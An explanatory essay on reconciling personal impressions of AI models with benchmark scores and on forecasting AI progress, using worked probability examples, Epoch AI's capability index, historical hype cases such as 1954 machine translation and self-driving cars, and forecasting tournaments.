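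Automatic tests can also be too lenient. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review AI-written code for SWE-bench tasks. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, often because of code quality. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted, but METR's estimate of one half already adjusts for this. The result supports a developer who complains that a model's code passes every test but is still a nuisance to maintain. It doesn't establish that the AI systems, which dated from 2024 and 2025, were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would.

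The Erdős benchmark also differs from ordinary mathematics by requiring proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about distances between points, its proof in ordinary language took 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the shorter proof could cite. A model could have a brilliant idea and still fail the benchmark because it could not do that extra work for $300. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

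Lean can also accept a correct proof that doesn't answer the intended question. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran a proof-search system on 353 Erdős statements written in Lean. The system settled nine statements from seven problems, but only four of those problems were unambiguously solved. In the other cases, it had settled a variant or one part of the problem, or the wording was open to interpretation. No proof checker can detect this, because the mismatch is between the formal statement and what a mathematician wanted to know.

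A mathematician might also want AI to do more than solve problems on its own. Sutherland, who distrusted OpenAI's claims about single prompts, told *Scientific American* that once or twice a model had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. A score on open problems wouldn't capture that kind of help. If he wants to forecast how useful the next model will be to him, a record of such occasions is more relevant than Astra's 3%.

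Tao adds a reason to expect the gap between scores and usefulness to grow. He quotes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to aim at results they can quote. The private tasks in the bookkeeper's folders may be few and badly chosen, but they have an advantage over every famous benchmark because no AI company is aiming at them.

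These are good reasons to distrust particular scores, but weaker reasons to trust an unrecorded impression, which can also suffer from a misleading pass criterion, as well as from selective memory and lucky answers. The First Proof referees and METR's maintainers used a better method. They applied expert judgment that a checker can't supply to a fixed set of answers that someone else had chosen, and the referees did not know which system had written which proof.

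### When an impression and a score disagree

Suppose the bookkeeper reads that the model she tried scores 93% on a published test of receipts, while her own estimate of its success rate is 44%. Before she decides that one of these figures is wrong, she should check that they measure the same thing, starting with the task, model version, harness and pass criterion.

In this case, the different pass criteria could explain the whole gap between the published score and her results. The published test marks each receipt separately, while she passes a sheet only if every receipt on it is right. With 12 receipts in a folder and independent errors, a model that gets 93% of receipts right will produce a perfect sheet 0.93^12, or 42%, of the time. This almost exactly matches her trials, so she has no reason to change her estimate. If errors tend to fall in the same few folders, the share of perfect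 sheets would be higher.

Comparing results by model name also requires care, because a company may change a model without changing its name, and the version in an app may have different tools or a lower effort setting than the one tested. As the earlier puzzle example showed, the harness alone can account for a large gap in results.

Now suppose another test is scored on whole folders, uses the same version and app, and gives a result of 80%. The disagreement is now real, and she should look at the transcripts, the full records of what the model did. Epoch AI and First Proof both publish these for at least some of their runs. She should draw them at random, because people choose unusual ones to discuss online. She should include both passes and failures, since the SWE-bench audit found good answers marked wrong and METR's maintainers found poor ones marked right. Ten passes are usually enough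 to reveal a common fault. If one pass in five is undeserved, a random ten will include at least one about 89% of the time.

She should read a random sample of her own saved attempts the same way. She may find that she uploaded blurred scans, or that she marked a sheet as failed because of a category another bookkeeper would accept.

If the transcripts don't settle the matter, she can run a small test for which the two sources predict different results, writing down the rules first. Ten new folders, each from a different client, would be enough, with one attempt per folder and a colleague to mark the results. She should expect about eight passes if the success rate is 80%, and four or five if it is her own 44%.

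She then has to combine all the evidence, weighting each source by how closely it matches her question. The published test may have used 500 folders, but if she counted it as 500 tries of her own, her actual results would barely affect her estimate. The test's size removes most of the uncertainty about the model's success rate on *those* folders. She is still unsure how far that rate will differ from the rate on hers, and more folders from the same test wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

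She can put this uncertainty into numbers. If the published rate is m, and she thinks the rate on her own folders differs from it with a standard deviation of s, then the test is worth about

m × (1 − m) ÷ s² − 1

tries of her own. This comes from the variance of the beta distribution. With m at 80% and s at 15 percentage points, the test is worth about six tries. If the folders came from firms very like her clients, and she set s at 5 points, it would be worth 63. The best guide to s is how far earlier models' published scores were from their results on her own folders.

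Six tries at an 80% success rate add 4.8 successes and 1.2 failures to the counts behind her 44% estimate, raising it to 51%. If seven of the ten fresh folders then pass, it rises to 56%. At that rate, using the model would take her about 23 minutes per folder on average, compared with 30 by hand.

The right weights depend on the question. If she were advising a large firm whose receipts look like those in the published test, she should give the test most of the weight and her own folders very little. If she wanted to know whether the new model is better than the last one, she would do best to compare their scores on the same test under the same rules, even if neither score is a good estimate of how often a sheet for one of her clients will be right.

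## From the model at hand to forecasts of later models

The bookkeeper's 56% applies to a single model. To forecast when a later one will get nearly every sheet right, she also has to judge how fast models are improving. If a model beats her expectations, she may have underestimated how good models already were, or progress may have sped up. The second explanation should change her forecast much more than the first.

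### A better model or faster progress

Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 15 points a year, and a forecaster wants to know when a model will beat the current best by 45 points. At that rate, it will take three years. Six months later, a new model arrives. She expected it to gain 7.5 points, which would have left 37.5 points to gain over the next 2.5 years.

It gains 12 points instead, leaving 33. If progress continues at 15 points a year, the wait is 33 ÷ 15 = 2.2 years, so the better model has brought the target about four months closer. But 12 points in six months is 24 points a year. If that rate continues, the wait is 33 ÷ 24, or about 1.4 years.

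She can weight these two answers by their probabilities. Suppose that before the release she gave the faster rate a 10% chance and the old rate 90%. Suppose also that six-month gains vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, because companies release models at irregular times and tests measure them imperfectly. A gain of 12 points equals the expected gain under the faster rate and is 1.5 standard deviations above the expected gain under the old rate. It is therefore about 3 times as likely under the faster rate, which raises her probability for that rate from 10% to 25%. The weighted average of the two waits is then 0.75 × 2.2 + 0.25 × 1.4, or 2.0 years.

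Before the release, the same weighting would have given her about 2.4 years, so the new model moves her forecast by about five months. If she had adopted 24 points a year as the new rate, the forecast would have moved by a year.

A second gain of 12 points, six months later, would raise the probability of the faster rate to about 50%. The increase should probably be a little larger, because the gain that follows an unusually good model tends to look small.

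### Epoch AI's trend and the newest models

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, is much like the index in the example. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI used data from 1 September 2026 to fit a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out. That line rises by 14 points a year, while the line for earlier kinds of model rises by 6.

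Comparing two consecutive releases gives a poor estimate of the trend's slope. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5's two-month-old record by 0.3 points, a rate of less than two points a year. Over the next two months the record rose by 4.8 points, a rate of about 27 points a year. Both results fit the same steady line, because GPT-5 Pro was about two points below it, the largest miss among the 13 models, and the next few releases caught up.

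Reasoning models raised both the level of the record score and its rate of growth. In September 2024, the new trend line started almost five points above the old one, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. A forecaster who noticed the jump but kept the old slope of 6 points a year would have predicted a record of about 148 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. If she had also ignored the jump, she would have predicted about 143. Most of her error would have come from missing the change in rate, which nobody could have measured from the first reasoning model alone. By April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 147, even the forecast that included the jump would have been six points too low, giving her good reason to change the slope.

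Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this explanation on four measures of progress. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well they predicted the later ones. On three of the measures, two separate lines predicted best, with a jump between them and growth two to three times as fast after it. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

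The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have been hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to do better. A forecaster should be less confident that progress has sped up in tasks such as giving legal advice or writing fiction.

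The choice of starting date matters too. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 and found that the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year.

The newest models raise the same problem. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Epoch AI's trend line gives about 168 for that month, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so a score that high had about a one in twenty chance if the old trend still held. Fable 5.2 scored 11.5 points higher than Fable 5 had five months earlier.

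If this was a single jump, later milestones on the index will arrive about five months early. If it was the start of a new rate of 27 points a year, a milestone 45 points further on is 20 months away instead of more than three years. One model isn't enough to tell which is right. Part of the gap may also come from a change in how the index is calculated, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, so a forecaster should take both models' scores from the same edition.

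OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon reached the same level. Zvi reports in the weekly newsletter *AI #195* that it matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index and came three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index. Fable 5.2 led the second index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Astra's results make it less likely that one lucky score explains the record, though both companies may be good at the same kinds of test.

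Early users were less impressed with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, Zvi concluded after trying it that it had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. His experience is a good reason not to switch models but weaker evidence that progress has slowed, because a company may be able to fix a model's working habits fairly quickly if the underlying ability is there.

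### Translation in 1954 and self-driving cars

On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had six grammar rules and a vocabulary of 250 words, and the researchers had chosen sentences it could handle. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, warned that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. But he predicted that within five years, perhaps three, computers might be translating several languages in important fields.

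In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the American government, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. It saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. It also remarked that the 1954 sentences were more readable than the translations of ordinary scientific text that computers produced about ten years later.

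The demonstration was real, but it was poor evidence for Dostert's forecast. The program used only 250 words, so the researchers could choose vocabulary and rules that worked together. A general translator needs tens of thousands of words, many with several meanings, and has to choose the right meaning from context. The 1954 program would have translated its sentences just as well whether or not its method could be extended to general translation, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. There was also no earlier system to compare it with, so nobody could have estimated a rate of progress.

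ALPAC was right about the next few years, but the limits it found in machine translation were not permanent. The US Air Force began using the Systran translation system in 1970, and machine translation is now in everyday use.

Early self-driving cars misled people in a different way, because they drove on real roads. In 1995, a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while the researchers on board worked the accelerator and brake. In 2012, Google released a video of a blind man riding in its self-driving car. That September, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened its fully driverless service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

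Tesla's October 2016 video began with the claim that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, a senior engineer on Tesla's driving software, testified in 2022 that the car had followed a route mapped in advance and that drivers had taken over during practice runs. In October 2016, Elon Musk also predicted that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none had done so by then.

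Even an honest video of a perfect drive would have been almost useless for predicting when such cars would be safe enough. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. A car 1,000 times as dangerous would have about one death per 100,000 miles, and would still finish a 20-mile drive without a death 99.98% of the time. The demonstrations were good evidence that a car could sometimes drive itself, but Brin and Musk needed evidence about how often it would fail and how quickly that rate was falling.

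### DALL·E 2 and Alexander's bet

Failures have also misled forecasters. Soon after Orr's first day with DALL·E 2, the main complaints were misspelt signs, badly drawn faces and muddled scenes. In a comment on *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, Gwern argued that known techniques would fix all of these. OpenAI had restricted faces deliberately. Gwern thought that the part of the system that drew objects worked well, and that the muddled scenes came from the part that processed the prompt. That part compressed the whole prompt into a fixed-size summary, and it had been trained to match pictures to captions, which seldom required it to distinguish a red box on a blue box from a blue box on a red one.

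Google soon announced Imagen, which used a much larger language model to process the prompt. Its published samples included clear lettering, and Google claimed better results on spatial relations. Gwern took this as strong support for his view.

Scott Alexander's bet shows how far those samples could be trusted. He set out the terms on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The best image model available on 1 June 2025 would make ten images for each of five prompts. One prompt was for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven perches on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its beak. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement between Alexander and his opponent, Vitor.

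In September 2022, three months into the bet, Alexander claimed he had won because Imagen had drawn three of the prompts correctly. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran a company that labels data for AI developers, had his staff check the pictures. The staff accepted only the cat in a top hat, because the llama had no clear bell on its tail and the farmer's basketball was more orange than red. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

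| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Chen's team |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 of 5 | Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

The grades depended partly on the judge. For instance, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five. Before Chen's team tested DALL·E 3, prediction market users had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%, and some were furious with the result. Gwern was not neutral either, since he had made an earlier prediction, but even Alexander's critics accepted the final result.

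Gwern and Alexander were right that these failures would not last, though even by Alexander's own grading they took about two and a half years to end, not the "few months" he had predicted. GPT-4o passed without the complete solution to AI that Vitor had thought might be necessary.

The bet also set a low standard for reliability. If each image had an independent 7% chance of being right, a model would pass each prompt about half the time and so have about an even chance of winning. Alexander reports that GPT-4o did much better, getting all five prompts right on the first try.

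In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered composition. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have been in the training data. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. Alexander's own post includes a new, more complicated prompt that GPT-4o could not get quite right.

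The failures Marcus found are good evidence against mastery, though he chose the prompts and does not say how many others he tried. Models have still improved since 2022, and he agreed that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL·E 2. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He reported finding half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, so he could test his prediction by trying again for an hour in December 2027, counting every prompt, and comparing the two failure rates.

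### The case that larger models would disappoint

Some people expected less from future models because they had used the existing ones so much. The blogger nostalgebraist, for example, ran a bot on several generations of language model and read tens of thousands of its outputs. He made this argument in an unfinished draft, *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021).

He agreed with enthusiasts that larger models would keep getting better at predicting text, and that a perfect predictor would need most human abilities, but he doubted that any affordable increase in size would make a model noticeably more intelligent. Larger models seemed to him to do the same things as small ones with fewer mistakes, though the mistakes they did make were just as senseless. In one of his examples, GPT-3 summarised a Harry Potter film in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital,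 then switched to a cheerful review.

He also had a good argument against judging progress from prompts. A model may fail because it misidentifies the task, so prompting tends to underestimate its ability. But larger models are better at both identifying the task and doing it, so someone who compares a small model with a large one can mistake an improvement in the first for an improvement in the second, and *overestimate* the rate of progress. For example, GPT-3's results from prompts with a few solved examples were mostly about as good as those of BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained separately for each task. Some of the abilities that looked new in GPT-3 were probably present in much smaller models.

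His notes for an unwritten section describe a similar error. People who hadn't seen GPT-2 before they tried GPT-3 were amazed mainly by things GPT-2 could already do, and they attributed those abilities to GPT-3's size. Running old and new models on the same tasks helps avoid this error.

Those warnings have held up better than his forecast. He expected larger models to remain weak at abstract reasoning and thought little would come of it. Models have since solved open mathematical problems. When nost published the draft in November 2021, he no longer fully endorsed it. He added that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed sudden improvement on some tasks around GPT-3's size, which he had thought hardly ever happened.

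In fairness, he was discussing what would happen if companies made language models larger. The systems that now do research mathematics also had extensive training in reasoning, and they use far more computing on each answer. His view of size alone could be partly right. But anyone who relied on it to forecast the abilities of AI systems would have been badly wrong, because companies could change more than size.

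### Forecasts of MATH and MMLU

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores that would be reached on several benchmarks by each June through 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests. The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% in 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. Much of the rise came from a single Google model, Minerva.

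Steinhardt then published his own probability distributions for MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023. The actual scores, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles. These results suggest he was neither too cautious nor too bold, though two results are a small sample. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Forecasters on another site, Hypermind, did well on MATH, but their whole distribution for MMLU was too low, even though they had an extra month of information.

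Steinhardt had warned that Hypermind's MMLU forecast looked too low. Its median was 72.5%, and he calculated that combining the advantages of two existing models would give about 74%. For MATH, he listed possible improvements, such as better prompts or more training data, and estimated how much each might add. He forgot that a larger model would usually learn from more data, and that a new model could be worse than the last one in some respects. The list still gave him a better basis for a forecast than the feeling that current models were bad at mathematics.

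The Forecasting Research Institute found a broader pattern of underestimates. In 2022 it ran a tournament for AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of forecasting many kinds of events. At first the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. AI passed that level in 2023. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts on four AI questions. On average, the experts had given a probability of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%. In 2026 the institute wrote that its median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

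These misses are a good reason to give fast progress more weight, but forecasters should make the correction only once. Steinhardt and the Metaculus users made their next forecasts after seeing the large miss of 2022, and the results fell near the middle of what they predicted. If they had raised those forecasts further because "people always underestimate AI", the forecasts would probably have been too high.

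### "Something Big Is Happening"

In February 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published an essay called *Something Big Is Happening* that tens of millions of people saw. He based it largely on his own work. He would describe an app, leave the computer for hours, and come back to find that the AI had built and tested it. He singled out two models released on 5 February, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. He compared the moment to February 2020, just before Covid changed most people's lives, and warned that within about one to five years AI would change other office jobs as it had changed programming.

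Marcus replied that Shumer gave no data on how often the apps worked. He also pointed out that METR's time horizon, which Shumer cited, requires a model to succeed only half the time. Other critics objected that a programmer can run code to see whether it works, while a legal brief has no such test. Epoch AI's analysis partly supports this objection, since the acceleration it found was mostly in subjects where a computer can check the answers. Shumer's own record also gave reason for caution. In 2024 he announced record scores for a model called Reflection 70B, and outside testers could not reproduce them.

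The index helps to separate what Shumer had noticed from what he predicted. Epoch AI's trend line was at 157.1 on the day the two models came out. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, so neither was ahead of the trend. METR's results were more favourable to him, since its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was well above what Cotra had expected, though with a very wide margin of error. Shumer may have been right that these models had crossed a threshold for his kind of work. This can happen even when progress is steady, because a small improvement may be enough that he no longer needs to check every step.

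His advice to people who had dismissed AI after trying an old or free version was sound. At 14 points a year, an opinion formed a year earlier misses 14 points of progress, which is most of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI's records of later models also show that capability kept rising quickly, as he expected. His forecast for other professions has not yet been settled, and one successful afternoon of programming was not strong evidence for it.

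Forecasts on Metaculus moved the other way over a longer period. At the end of 2024, the median forecast for the first general AI system was around 2031. By July 2026 it was October 2032, although companies had released dozens of stronger models in between.

That does not have to mean the new models disappointed anyone. If forecasters already expected strong releases, those releases were no reason to bring the date forward. Such dates also move back as time passes. Suppose someone in January 2025 gives a 10% chance to each of the ten years from 2025 to 2034. Her median is the end of 2029. If general AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, an outcome she gave an 80% chance, the eight remaining years are equally likely and her median moves back a year to the end of 2030. This happens even if she has learned nothing else about the rate of progress.
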